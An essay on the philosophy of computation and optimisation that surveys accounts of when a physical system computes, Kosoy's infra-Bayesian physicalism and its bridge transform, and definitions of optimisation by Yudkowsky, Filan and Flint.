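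Oddly, on Horsman and colleagues' account, whether a machine computed can depend on what happens after it has finished. If the user leaves before decoding the result, the machine goes through the same physical changes but does not compute. They compare this to Egyptian hieroglyphs, which communicated nothing during the centuries when nobody could read them. It is also unclear how the account applies to a brain, unless one part of the brain uses another. And if a program can be the user of a calculator, we can ask what uses the program. At some point there must be something that represents without being used by anything else, and we would need a separate account of that.

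### Usefulness

Schweizer instead keeps the permissive definition, on which any mapping will do. In his view there is no deep fact about whether a system really computes, only mappings that are more or less useful to us. A desktop computer is useful because we can read off results we did not already know. A rock also computes in the permissive sense, but a mapping onto it is useless because we have to know the whole run of the computation before we can write the mapping.

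Schweizer's main argument against causal conditions uses a computation done by hand. He takes a small Turing machine that adds one to a number written as a row of 1s, and types out each stage of its tape as it turns 11 into 111. He typed every line, so no line causes the next, but he still counts the lines as a physical run of the machine. The natural reply is that Schweizer ran the machine and the page is a record of the run, because he, not the page, would have produced different lines if the starting number had been different.

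He also argues that no device fully meets the counterfactual condition. A calculator limited to six digits cannot add a million to a million, and no physical machine could process a row of 1s longer than the universe can hold. The objection holds for Turing machines, whose tapes have no end. But a calculator can fully implement a finite automaton that adds numbers of up to six digits, so we need only be careful about which machine we say it implements.

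Schweizer accepts that usefulness depends on people's purposes and measuring instruments. Two people who know all the physical facts could therefore disagree about which descriptions are worth giving. They should still agree on how well each description predicts, and Schweizer, like Dennett, treats predictive success as objective.

### When the mapping does all the work

The complexity condition, associated with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, is based on how much work a computer saves, which is a part of its usefulness that we can count. It compares the work of getting an answer with the system's help, including encoding the question and decoding the result, with the work of getting the same answer without it. If the system saves no work, the mapping did the whole computation.

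"Work" here means the number of elementary steps, or sometimes the amount of memory, that a calculation needs as its input gets longer. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the method taught in schools takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions. With a large enough calculator, we key in 200 digits and read off at most 200 more. To read the product off a rock's temperatures, we have to choose labels for them that give the right product, which means doing the multiplication ourselves.

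A device that printed the 10,000 small products and left us to add them up would have done part of the work. Other devices could do a little more or a little less, so the condition places systems on a scale, with the rock at the bottom.

Computer scientists have a standard dividing line between polynomial and faster growth. The number of steps grows polynomially if it stays below some fixed power of the input length n, such as n². Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is faster. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Accepting any mapping that takes only polynomially many steps to apply would still let us do the whole multiplication while "reading" the rock, because multiplication itself takes only polynomially many steps.

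The line drawn by the complexity condition also concerns what happens as inputs get longer without limit, so it doesn't apply to a thermostat, whose table has only six entries. For a single gate, reading the output voltage takes about as much effort as working out the answer. The condition works best against the claim that a wall runs a word processor, and is of little use for very simple systems. Even for large systems, we often don't know the least work that a problem requires, so we can't be sure how much work a system saves.

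### Wolpert and Korbel's definition

Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, combine the mapping and the resources it requires in one mathematical framework. They are mainly interested in systems that nobody built as computers, such as cells, brains and insect colonies. These systems have no designer who decided in advance what each physical state stands for, the way a laptop's designer did for its voltages.

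They describe the physical system by a set X of states, a set T of times, and a rule f that takes the state at one time to the state at a later time. The computation has its own set Y of abstract states and its own rule g. An encoding map φ assigns each abstract state y a group φ(y) of physical states, and no two groups overlap. The decoding map φ⁻¹ goes the other way, from a physical state to the abstract state whose group it belongs to. The physical system emulates the computation if, for every abstract state y and all times t and t′,

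f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y)).

If the system starts in any physical state in the group for y, it ends up in the group for whatever state the computation reaches from y. We can therefore find out what the computation does to y by picking any physical state in the group for y, letting it evolve, and decoding the result.

The second hand of a clock ticks through sixty positions. If we decode even positions as 0 and odd positions as 1, the hand emulates an automaton that alternates between 0 and 1. If we decode successive positions as A, B, C, A, B, C and so on, it emulates one that cycles through three states. It cannot emulate one that cycles through seven states, because after sixty ticks the hand is back where it started, but the automaton has completed eight cycles and taken four more steps. We would have to decode the same position as two different states.

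The definition therefore rules out some mappings, and it covers every state in each group, not just those on the actual run. It does not rule out Chalmers's clock and dial, because every cell in that grid leads to a cell with the correct next label. Wolpert and Korbel ask for the set of all computations that a system emulates, rather than a single one, and prove that this set is often infinite. Their proof relies on universal machines, which take a program and some data and run the program on the data. If a physical system can act as a universal machine, we can choose any program and consider only the starting states that encode it. Under that decoding, the system computes whatever the program computes, so it can perform many computations in the same ordinary sense that one laptop can run many programs.

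Whoever applies the framework has to choose the variables that make up X, the system's boundary and the times that count, and then decide which of the many computations matters. (The bridge transform, a construction from a different research programme, aims to identify computations without being given a decoding map.) Wolpert and Korbel note that some neuroscientists narrow the choice by assuming that a brain performs some task as well as possible and then asking what computation would achieve this. But for most natural systems, nobody knows what the task is. Using this approach to define optimisation by what a system computes would also be circular, because identifying the computation would require already knowing what the system optimises.

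Wolpert and Korbel add that people nearly always want, though they seldom say so, to forbid mappings that hide a computation. In the extreme case, the encoded starting state already contains the final answer, and the system only has to leave it unchanged. They propose to allow only encoding and decoding maps that run in polynomial time. This is also practical, since otherwise we might never finish loading the question or reading the result. But they note that if the computation is itself harder than polynomial, we may want to allow equally powerful maps, and they sketch a looser limit for such cases.

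A polynomial limit on decoding can also fail to rule out Chalmers's device that outputs 0 and records its inputs. To test a 20-digit number for primality by trying every divisor, the tester may need about ten billion steps. By then the recorder holds the number followed by ten billion blanks. If the limit depends on the length of the physical state, the decoder has time to repeat all those divisions, and the recorder still counts as a prime tester. If it depends on the length of the tester's own state, which is only a few dozen digits, repeating the divisions takes too long as the numbers grow. Wolpert and Korbel mention both ways of measuring length. Aaronson's comparison handles the case better, because using the recorder doesn't reduce the number of divisions we have to do.

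### One gate, two functions

These conditions do not determine what even one of the simplest electronic components computes. The gate in the table below has two inputs and gives a high voltage only when both are high. Bishop and Nasuto credit the example to Spencer and colleagues (2013).

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
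| low | high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The fourth column is the function AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The last column, for the same gate, is OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1.

The counterfactual condition can't decide between AND and OR, because the table already lists what the gate would do with every combination of inputs, and both labellings match every row. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts can't decide between them either, since each wire is a separate part under both labellings. Each voltage carries exactly as much information as the digit it stands for, so both mappings look robust, and swapping 0s and 1s takes almost no work. A designer's intention, a user's convention or the content of the signals could settle the choice, but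 those are the conditions most likely to depend on something outside the gate.

Bishop and Nasuto conclude that even at this basic level, what a system computes depends on an observer's mapping. They concede that larger systems allow fewer consistent readings. Some functions also stay the same when we swap the labels 0 and 1. For example, a device that outputs the majority value of its three inputs computes majority under both labellings.

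Piccinini thinks the ambiguity is harmless. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) reports his view that it is arbitrary which digit we call 0 and which we call 1, but the mechanism determines which voltages belong together. AND and OR are then two names for one pattern, in which the gate outputs one of the two voltages only if it receives that voltage on both wires. Connecting the gate to something can also settle which name fits. Suppose that two smoke detectors feed it and its output controls a siren. If the detectors signal smoke with a high voltage and the siren sounds on high, the siren sounds only when both detect smoke. If they signal smoke with a low voltage and the siren sounds on low, it sounds when either does. The wiring would make this difference even if nobody had labelled the voltages.

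Shagrir gives a harder version with three voltage levels. The gate's output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. If we group medium with low and call high 1, the gate computes AND. If we group medium with high and call low 0, it computes OR. High stands for 1 in both cases, so the ambiguity now lies in the grouping, and Piccinini said the grouping was not arbitrary. Piccinini could answer that the gate distinguishes three levels and therefore computes a three-valued function, and that AND and OR are simplified descriptions of it. That seems right for the gate on its own. But if the gate is connected to a part that responds to medium and high in the same way, the OR description captures every difference in the gate's output that affects that part. Shagrir holds that the choice of grouping depends on what the signals represent.

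### Does computation need a mapmaker?

A 2026 dispute about whether AI could be conscious revived the question of whether computation exists only relative to an interpreter. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that it does. He holds that a computation's abstract states are concepts, which exist only in the mind of someone who has formed them from experience. He concludes that the mapping cannot be inside the machine and belongs instead to a "mapmaker", an agent who assigns symbols to physical states.

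Lerchner accepts that a transistor settles into stable voltages whether or not anyone is watching. He calls this discretisation, and distinguishes it from alphabetisation, which is assigning those stable states to a finite set of symbols such as 0 and 1. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is physically real but doesn't affect the computation if both voltages count as the same symbol. He infers that what happens in the computation depends on the mapmaker's rules for assigning symbols, not on the physics.

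That inference seems too quick. Every large-scale description ignores some real events. Two molecules can swap places in a gas without changing its pressure, but the pressure doesn't depend on the rules of whoever measures it. If the next transistor responds in the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts, the two voltages are equivalent within the circuit itself, and the person making the mapping adds only the name of the symbol.

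Ma and Kanai develop a reply along these lines, which they call intrinsic computational functionalism. They concede that the observer is free to choose what to call a system's states. For instance, they agree that nothing about the series of voltages in one of Lerchner's examples favours reading it as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock prices. But they separate naming states from choosing which variables to study and which changes to try out on them. A choice of variables can be wrong about the system, because it may lead us to expect effects that don't occur when we intervene, whereas swapping names leaves every prediction the same.

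One proposal uses two tests for whether a computational property belongs to the system itself. First, the property must stay the same when we rename the system's variables without altering how they affect one another. Second, it must rest on variables that constrain one another, so that changing one affects others. The behaviour of a gate that can be read as either AND or OR passes the first test if we describe it as the pattern common to both, but fails if we insist on one of those names. A recording of a run fails the second test because changing one frame does not change the later frames. The bending metal strip in a thermostat also fails the second test. It responds reliably to temperature, but at the level of description used in the proposal it has only one variable, so there is no other variable for it to constrain.

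A defender of Lerchner can answer that choosing which interventions to allow is a way of choosing an alphabet. Bishop and Nasuto, who side with him, make a similar point about mechanisms in general. They argue that the physical facts do not settle where a system ends, what its states are or what counts as an input, so someone has to decide. On their view, even a very good fit between a description and a mechanism is a relation between the two, not a property of the mechanism alone.

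Ma and Kanai grant part of this. They claim only that once the boundary, the variables and the possible interventions are fixed, the system's behaviour determines the right level of detail. That still requires a criterion for "right", and they acknowledge that existing criteria can pick out different levels in the same system. But the remaining choices are much more limited than Putnam's freedom to group the states of a rock however he liked, and other sciences face them too. A biologist has to decide where the circulatory system ends and which variables to measure, but can still be wrong about whether the heart pumps blood.

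## A formal theory of which computations the universe runs

The conditions discussed so far restrict which mappings from a particular object onto a computation count as legitimate. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy, 2021) instead starts from a hypothesis about the whole universe and derives which programs the universe runs. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), developed the theory with Alexander Appel.

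The theory is meant to describe an agent that knows it is part of the world. In the usual mathematical models, an agent states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations. The laws of physics aren't stated in those terms, so the agent also needs very complicated bridge rules that translate particles into, say, the pixels of its camera. In an interview with Filan (2022), *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives the example of someone throwing a towel over the camera. The agent might suppose that a constant of nature changes whenever all its pixels go black. It takes this hypothesis seriously because, in terms of pixels, it is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics, even though it is extremely complex in terms of particles, where it has to single out one camera in the universe. Kosoy therefore wants the agent to state its hypotheses in physical terms and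 then look for itself inside them, which requires a rule for saying which programs a universe runs.

### Belief without a single probability

"Infra-Bayesian" refers to an imprecise kind of belief. Suppose a bag holds 100 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone with ordinary credences assigns a single probability to drawing yellow, while someone with an imprecise belief keeps a set of probability distributions, in which red always has probability 0.3 and yellow has anything from 0 to 0.7. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Kosoy's agents choose the action whose expected utility is highest in the worst case. They would rather bet on red than on yellow, because the expected value of a bet on red is 0.3 of the prize, while that of a bet on yellow could be zero.

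Averaging over the set would turn it back into a single distribution, but Kosoy explains to Filan that this can stop an agent from learning. Suppose an agent sees one bit a day, and the bits on even days follow a rule it could learn. It knows nothing about the odd days, so it treats them as fair coin tosses. If the odd bits come up 1 only a third of the time, the agent may fail to learn the rule for the even days. An agent that keeps a set of distributions is guaranteed its worst-case utility as long as the true distribution is in the set.

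### Programs, physics and a joint belief

The theory has three basic parts:

- Γ (gamma) is a set of "computational universes". Each assigns an output to every program on a list. In one, the program that multiplies 7 by 9 outputs 63; in another, it outputs 16. Programs that never halt get an output too, which does no harm because nothing physical could contradict it.
- Φ (phi) is the set of possible physical states, or of whole physical histories. Each hypothesis can describe these in its own terms, such as tennis balls or quantum fields.
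- Θ (theta) is a hypothesis, a joint belief about Γ and Φ. It is a set of distributions over pairs, each made of one computational universe and one physical state.

Θ can link programs to physics. For example, when a laptop is partway through a long calculation, we don't know the program's output or the number that will appear on the screen, but we expect them to match.

### The bridge transform

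On Kosoy's account, the universe runs a program if the physical facts would have to be different if the program's output were different. The bridge transform makes this precise by turning Θ into a belief about triples (y, α, x), where y is a computational universe, x is a physical state, and α is the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. If every member of α gives 63 for 7 × 9, the universe runs that multiplication. If some members give 16 and others 42, nothing physical can depend on the answer. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), that would mean nobody had ever typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, or even arranged 63 things in a 7 by 9 grid.

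A distribution over triples belongs to the transformed belief if it passes two tests:

1. In every triple with non-zero probability, y is a member of α.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ. Replace each y by s(y), delete the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. What remains must belong to Θ.

So if we keep the physical state fixed and change the outputs in any way the physical facts allow, we never reach a combination that Θ rules out. Deleting triples removes probability, so Kosoy works with "contributions", which are like distributions except that their probabilities may add up to less than 1. If Θ contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one, including the empty one.

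Suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one screen. We know nothing about the output. In one universe the screen copies the output, so Θ allows the (output, screen) pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) in any proportions. In the other the screen is stuck at 0, so Θ allows (0, 0) and (1, 0).

| Output y | Outputs left open, α | Screen x | Copying screen | Stuck screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | 0 | allowed | allowed |
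| 0 | {0, 1} | 0 | ruled out | allowed |
| 1 | {1} | 1 | allowed | ruled out |
| 1 | {1} | 0 | ruled out | allowed |
| 1 | {0, 1} | 0 | ruled out | allowed |

To check the triple (0, {0, 1}, 0), we let s swap the two outputs. This gives (1, {0, 1}, 0), which we keep because 1 is in α. Dropping α leaves the pair (1, 0), meaning that the output is 1 and the screen shows 0. This is possible with the stuck screen but not with the copying screen. For (0, {0}, 0), the same swap changes the output to 1, which is not in α, so we delete the triple. That leaves the empty contribution, which is always in Θ.

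With the copying screen, every allowed triple leaves only one output possible, so the universe certainly runs the program. Only some allowed triples do this with the stuck screen, and the others leave both outputs possible, so the universe may or may not run the program.

In an intermediate case, the screen shows the wrong bit one time in ten, so it shows 0 with probability 0.9 when the output is 0 and with probability 0.1 when the output is 1. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability of the program not running is the overlap between the two distributions, here 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. This matches an equivalent description of the screen, in which it copies the output 80% of the time and otherwise shows a bit chosen by a fair coin toss.

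None of this works with ordinary credences. Suppose we give each output a probability of exactly 0.5 while the screen is stuck. If s sends both outputs to 0, it turns any distribution that leaves both outputs open into one that gives output 0 too much probability. Every full distribution that passes the tests therefore leaves only one output open, so the program would count as running even though it doesn't affect the screen.

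### Finding an agent and measuring its intelligence

Kosoy treats an agent as a program that takes a history of actions and observations and outputs the next action. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent checks whether the physical universe would look different depending on whether it raised its left or its right hand on seeing one. If so, the universe runs the agent's program with a red room as input, which on this theory is what it means for the agent to exist and see a red room.

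The number of copies makes no difference. Kosoy argues that, in general, nobody can say how many copies of an AI there are. An AI running on two servers in different rooms looks like two copies, but it is unclear how many to count if it runs on one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors, or on one with thicker wires.

The theory also includes a measure of how intelligent a program is, relative to a prior over hypotheses and a loss function, which scores outcomes by how bad they are. The loss depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. If a policy is a rule for choosing actions, then

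g = −log Pr(a random policy does at least as well as the program's own policy).

With logarithms to base 2, a program that only one random policy in 1,024 can match has a g of 10 bits. To infer a program's goal, Kosoy has tentatively suggested taking its g for each candidate goal and subtracting the length in bits of the goal's shortest description. A table has a very high g for the goal of being exactly that table, but describing that goal takes so many bits that the table doesn't count as much of an agent.

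A program's score depends heavily on how we draw the random policies. If every pattern of answers is equally likely, a program that makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices and always answers no has a g of 1,000 bits for the goal of always answering no. Because that goal also takes very few bits to describe, the program would count as a very capable agent by this measure. Kosoy and Appel suggest giving simpler policies more probability. Always answering no is then a likely draw, so the program's score falls sharply.

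The measure covers more than outward behaviour. Kosoy gives the agent a computer that can run other programs, and counts the agent's choices of which programs to run as actions. Two agents that act identically on the rest of the world can therefore differ in what they compute, much as Chalmers's prime tester differs from the device that just outputs 0.

### The monotonicity principle

The stuck screen shows that the bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program but never that it doesn't. Kosoy's reason is that any physical description may be a coarse-graining of a more detailed one, and the extra detail may contain more programs. She tells Filan that something beneath quantum fields may encode a great many suffering people.

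*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) works around this by considering the highest probability that the universe does not run the agent on a given history, because the highest probability that it does is always 1. These values don't exactly match the probabilities of textbook quantum mechanics, but they are close to 1 for very unlikely observations and close to 0 for very likely ones.

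Because of this asymmetry, an agent that plans for the worst case acts as if running more programs could never make things worse, which Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. If the agent would prefer a program not to run, its worst case is that the program is running anyway, whatever it does. For a selfish agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, seeing both must be at least as good as seeing one, and seeing neither must be the worst outcome. Death is therefore the worst thing that can happen to a selfish agent, and having extra copies of itself can never be bad for it.

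*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) gives a more disturbing case. An agent agrees to create a person and torture them for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, so it assumes that countless copies of this torture already exist, perhaps inside quarks, and that one more adds almost no badness. It assumes no hidden copies of the ice cream, because those would be good. The argument requires that exact copies of a bad event add less and less badness, which many people find plausible and Kosoy's view of copies implies.

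Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if we also assume that anything might be simulated somewhere. She had assumed this because it makes hypotheses behave well when someone describes the world in more detail, but she did not know whether it was necessary. She and Appel had considered several responses, including that humans are not consistent physicalists and that we should accept the consequences. In a later comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, she called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

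### A transform that can say no

The 2025 post, for which Kosoy devised the mathematics, removes the principle, so an agent can now prefer that some programs not run. The post replaces the original transform with a "conservative" one, under which a program runs only if there is a reason in the hypothesis why it must. Roughly, where the original allows both a smaller and a larger α, the conservative transform keeps only the larger. The verdict on the copying screen doesn't change. For the stuck screen, the only triples that remain are those that leave both outputs open, so the universe definitely does not run the program.

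The drawback of this change is that learning something can introduce a possibility we had ruled out, when it should only eliminate possibilities. Suppose there is only one possible physical state and we know nothing about a program's output. The conservative transform implies that the program is not running. If we then learn that the output is 1, it implies that the program is running. The original transform avoided this problem by never ruling out that the program was running. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also notes that nobody has proved how well such agents would learn, or that some set of reasonable requirements determines a single bridge transform.

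### Rocks and the four demands

Suppose we label a rock's temperature at noon "composite" and claim that the rock has tested whether 91 is prime. If the testing program had output "prime" instead, the rock would have been just as warm. A hypothesis that describes only the sunlight and the rock therefore gives us no reason to think that the universe runs the program. This resembles Chalmers's counterfactual condition, except that Kosoy varies the program's output instead of the rock's state.

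But another hypothesis could hold that the rock is at that temperature exactly when 91 is composite, and no observation of the rock would refute it. Filan asked whether someone has to specify which physical situations count as which programs. Kosoy answered that the agent starts with every such link possible, favours simple hypotheses and narrows them down with evidence. Putnam's arbitrary mapping therefore becomes an arbitrary hypothesis, which the agent would disfavour mainly because it is complex. This should be enough to rule out a rock running a word processor, since the hypothesis would have to specify a link for every step, while a short rule covers a laptop. Complexity is less decisive against a hypothesis that links the rock to a single fact about 91, and Kosoy and Appel did not specify exactly how to measure simplicity.

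Under this theory, rocks run some programs. If a 7 by 9 grid of bottles is enough to run 7 × 9, then a warming rock presumably runs programs that calculate how heat spreads through it. That seems harmless, since it doesn't make the rock an agent.

Clear cases of computing and of pursuing a goal fit the theory well. Belief fits less well, because the theory's measure of intelligence takes a prior as given instead of finding one in the program. Someone who thinks there is milk in the fridge may be running a program with a certain history of observations, but that history only includes what they have seen, not what they believe.

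The theory allows an agent to fail, since a program can do better than nearly all random policies and still lose. It has more trouble with errors in calculation, since under it neither of these cases is a calculation done wrongly. A screen that always shows the opposite of a program's output still depends on that output, so the universe runs the program just as surely as with the copying screen. A faulty calculator that prints 5 whatever we type gives no evidence that anything is adding.

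The theory's verdicts depend less on an observer's choices than those of most other theories. Swapping the names of two voltages doesn't change the verdict, so a gate that we can read as AND or OR runs both, provided that the hypothesis records how the two functions are related. Under the original transform, two people who describe the world at different levels of detail won't contradict each other either, because more detail can only reveal more programs. But the verdict also depends on how much arithmetic the hypothesis contains. If it already fixes 7 × 9 as 63, it implies that the universe runs 7 × 9 somewhere. We could require the hypothesis to leave outputs open except where physics depends on them, but someone would then have to decide which outputs physics depends on.

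Readers have also asked what Φ contributes, since the loss function doesn't depend on it and the agent discards it after applying the bridge transform. Kosoy replied that Φ may affect which hypotheses count as simple, but conceded that the theory might be reformulated without it. The 2025 post partly does this by defining hypotheses directly as beliefs about Γ and α, subject to two consistency rules, and treating the details of Φ as unimportant. Such a hypothesis can include the belief that the universe runs a word processor without including any physical facts that make this true. To find out whether the laptop or the wall is running it, we would still have to choose a boundary, use Φ to describe what is inside, and work out how those states depend on the program's output.

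## Definitions of optimisation tested against cases

Even if everyone agreed on which programs a physical system runs, we would still have to say which of them optimise. Defining an optimiser as a system whose behaviour maximises some utility function excludes nothing. For any system, we can write a function that equals 1 if the system does exactly what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, and the system maximises that function. As with Putnam's rock, we have fitted the description to what has already happened. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, point out that by this standard even a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

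Dovetail's *Defining optimization* doesn't treat these made-to-order goals as a serious threat, but it says a good definition should explain what is wrong with them.

### Optimisation in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, takes a system's preferences as given and measures how small a target it hit. We rank all the possible outcomes, count those at least as good as the one the system achieved, and calculate

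optimisation power = −log₂(number at least as good ÷ number of possible outcomes).

The second-best outcome out of eight scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. Kosoy's measure of intelligence has the same form, except that it compares policies instead of outcomes.

Suppose someone ranks the 1,024 possible settings of a panel of ten switches, and a machine puts the panel into the best one. Only one setting in 1,024 is that good, so the machine scores 10 bits. Another observer cares only about the top sixteen settings and records the other 1,008 as a single state. This gives 17 states, so the machine scores log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, for the same event.

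Weighting the states by probability removes this disagreement. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of doing at least as well if nobody had acted. If every setting of the panel was equally likely by default, the state "wrong" has probability 1,008/1,024 and the best setting still has probability 1/1,024, so both observers get 10 bits of optimisation.

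But then someone has to choose the default. Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, imagines space probes that land all over a cloud-covered planet, roll a long way and end up in clusters. If we expected them to stay where they landed, the clustering counts as many bits of optimisation. Once we learn that the planet is full of craters, we would expect the clustering, and most of the bits disappear. Altair accepts that the amount of optimisation depends on the default we choose. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* was less satisfied with this. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the reader argued that finding the right default for each place is most of the work of saying what makes a task hard.

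We also need a way to know a system's preferences. If 30 coin flips give a random-looking sequence, we could say that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, but stating this goal takes 30 bits, as many as reporting the flips. Yudkowsky therefore requires that describing a system's goal and power shortens our total description of what happens. He also requires that no better description leaves out the goal. This rules out a coin that always lands heads, for the same reason that it rules out Dennett's lectern. Describing a system by its goal is most useful when we can't predict its next steps but can predict where it will end up.

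Yudkowsky admits that this test depends on what the observer knows. A mind powerful enough to model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine might not need to describe people as optimising. The test therefore doesn't meet the requirement that two people who know all the physical facts should agree, unless they also have the same ability to calculate.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Kosoy about infra-Bayesian physicalism, objects to definitions that say a system optimises for a goal if the goal is achieved much better than it would be if the system were missing or randomly scrambled. Without its cap, a bottle would lose water through evaporation or spills, so the cap would count as optimising for keeping water in the bottle. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose.

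Yudkowsky can exclude the cap as an optimiser, because "a rigid object of this shape" describes it better than any goal does. Filan's other example, his liver, is harder to exclude because it has no short mechanical description. It seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his income, but without it he would be dead and his bank balance would be lower. Given how the rest of his body works, the liver could also do hardly anything differently that would make him richer. A natural reply is that the liver responds to his blood, not to his bank account, and would work the same way if someone emptied the account. That seems right, but the reply no longer relies on comparing the world with and without the liver.

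Definitions of this type can also miss optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines that he is playing Go well by thinking through the consequences of each move. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so by these definitions he isn't optimising for a win.

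A reader of Filan's post replied that if he wanted his side to win by any means, failing to let Shin play was a mistake. But Filan did not know that Shin was there, and the reader's own example shows why such ignorance matters. Alice lives in a room with a button that destroys beautiful paintings, but people have given her every reason to believe that pressing it creates them. If we judge by results alone, Alice is optimising for the destruction of paintings. We can avoid that conclusion only by considering what she believes, so a definition of optimisation that allows for mistakes may first need a definition of belief.

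### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) avoids the comparison with a case where the system is missing by treating everything involved as one system. Flint calls a system optimising if it tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, towards a smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way.

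His first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It stores an estimate x, which starts at 1, and adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step, it subtracts a thousandth of this function's slope, 4x(x² − 2), from x. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates keep rising towards 1.41421. If we overwrite the estimate with 1.8 while the program is running, the slope is about 8.9 and the next estimate is about 1.791. The estimates then fall towards the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed a central variable like this.

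Flint says that every basin has an edge, and we can find this one by changing the estimate. The program stops if we set the estimate to 0, because the slope there is 0, and if we set it to 100, each step overshoots by more than the last.

Flint describes optimising systems along three dimensions:

- Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A ball in a valley rolls back if we push it up the slope, but a barrier would stop it. A robot that wants the ball at the bottom would lift it over the barrier, so adding the robot makes the system more robust.
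- Duality is how far we can separate the part that optimises from the part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase is easy to separate from the vase. A growing tree has no such division.
- Retargetability is whether a tiny change could give the system a different target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory might make it put the vase somewhere else. To make a tree aim for leaves of another shape, we would have to edit the DNA in all its cells.

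The table gives Flint's verdicts on six cases.

| System | Target | After a disturbance | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root program | Estimate equal to √2 | The estimate returns to √2 | Yes |
| Ball in a valley | Ball at the bottom | The ball rolls down again | Yes, weakly |
| Tree in a sealed plot | Tree at its full size | It grows a new trunk even if someone cuts it at the base | Yes |
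| Moving billiard balls | One resting arrangement | The balls stop somewhere else | No |
| Satellite | Its current orbit | It stays in the new orbit | No |
| Capped bottle of water | Water inside the bottle | A molecule placed outside stays outside | No |

The bottle also fails because the water starts inside and stays there, so the bottle's basin is no larger than its target. On the liver case, Flint says that a person earning money and the economy together form an optimising system, and that in general there is no answer to which part is doing the optimising. He compares this to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This resolves the liver case, but it is less help to someone who has found that a company and its software together optimise for something and wants to know which of them to inspect.

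Several of the other verdicts depend on the choice of target. Billiard balls always come to rest, though not in a particular arrangement. If we record only their speeds, they go from a wide range of states to a single one, even if we disturb them on the way. A satellite in low orbit loses height because of drag, so it tends towards the ground from many different orbits. Flint would have to accept both as optimising systems with uninteresting targets, or explain why they differ from the ball in the valley.

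Many people think that the ball in the valley shouldn't count either. The rock in the morning sun is similar. If its surroundings stay at a steady temperature, it approaches that temperature from any starting point, and does so again if we pour cold water on it. Flint answers that optimisation comes in degrees and that the ball has very little of it. The Dovetail researchers accept that simple systems like these optimise, and reserve the word "agent" for the more interesting cases. That is consistent, but it means we learn almost nothing from hearing that an AI system optimises until we know what it optimises for and how robustly.

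The definition also excludes some systems that look like clear cases of optimisation. Some programs minimise a function in one step, by using algebra to find where its slope is zero. For (x − 3)², the slope is 2x − 6, so the answer is 3. Such a program makes no series of estimates that someone could disturb. We could treat the computer's initial state as the starting point, but overwriting the answer before the program prints it would ruin the result, because the program never revisits it. A guard who keeps a chess set in a certain position, and gives up if anyone moves a piece, has a goal but no basin larger than the target. A racer who always wants to go faster has no final target.

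### What makes a target small

Flint requires the target to be small compared with the basin, so we need a way to compare their sizes. Counting the states doesn't work if there are infinitely many. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* gives the example of a square-root algorithm that starts from any positive number and ends in a narrow interval around the right answer. In the mathematical sense, that interval contains as many numbers as the whole range of starting points. We could compare lengths instead, but that would add a measure to the definition.

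Even in a finite system, irrelevant details can enlarge the basin. Suppose we attach ten spring-loaded switches to a machine, each of which returns to "off" a moment after anyone touches it. The basin now has 1,024 times as many configurations, while the target is no larger. The machine looks like a far more powerful optimiser, though it is no better at whatever it did before.

A more basic difficulty is that Flint applies his definition to physically closed systems, which in classical mechanics can't squeeze a large set of exact states into a smaller one. An exact state gives the position and momentum of every particle, and any set of exact states has a volume in the space of all of them. By Liouville's theorem, the set can stretch and fold as a closed system evolves, but its volume never changes.

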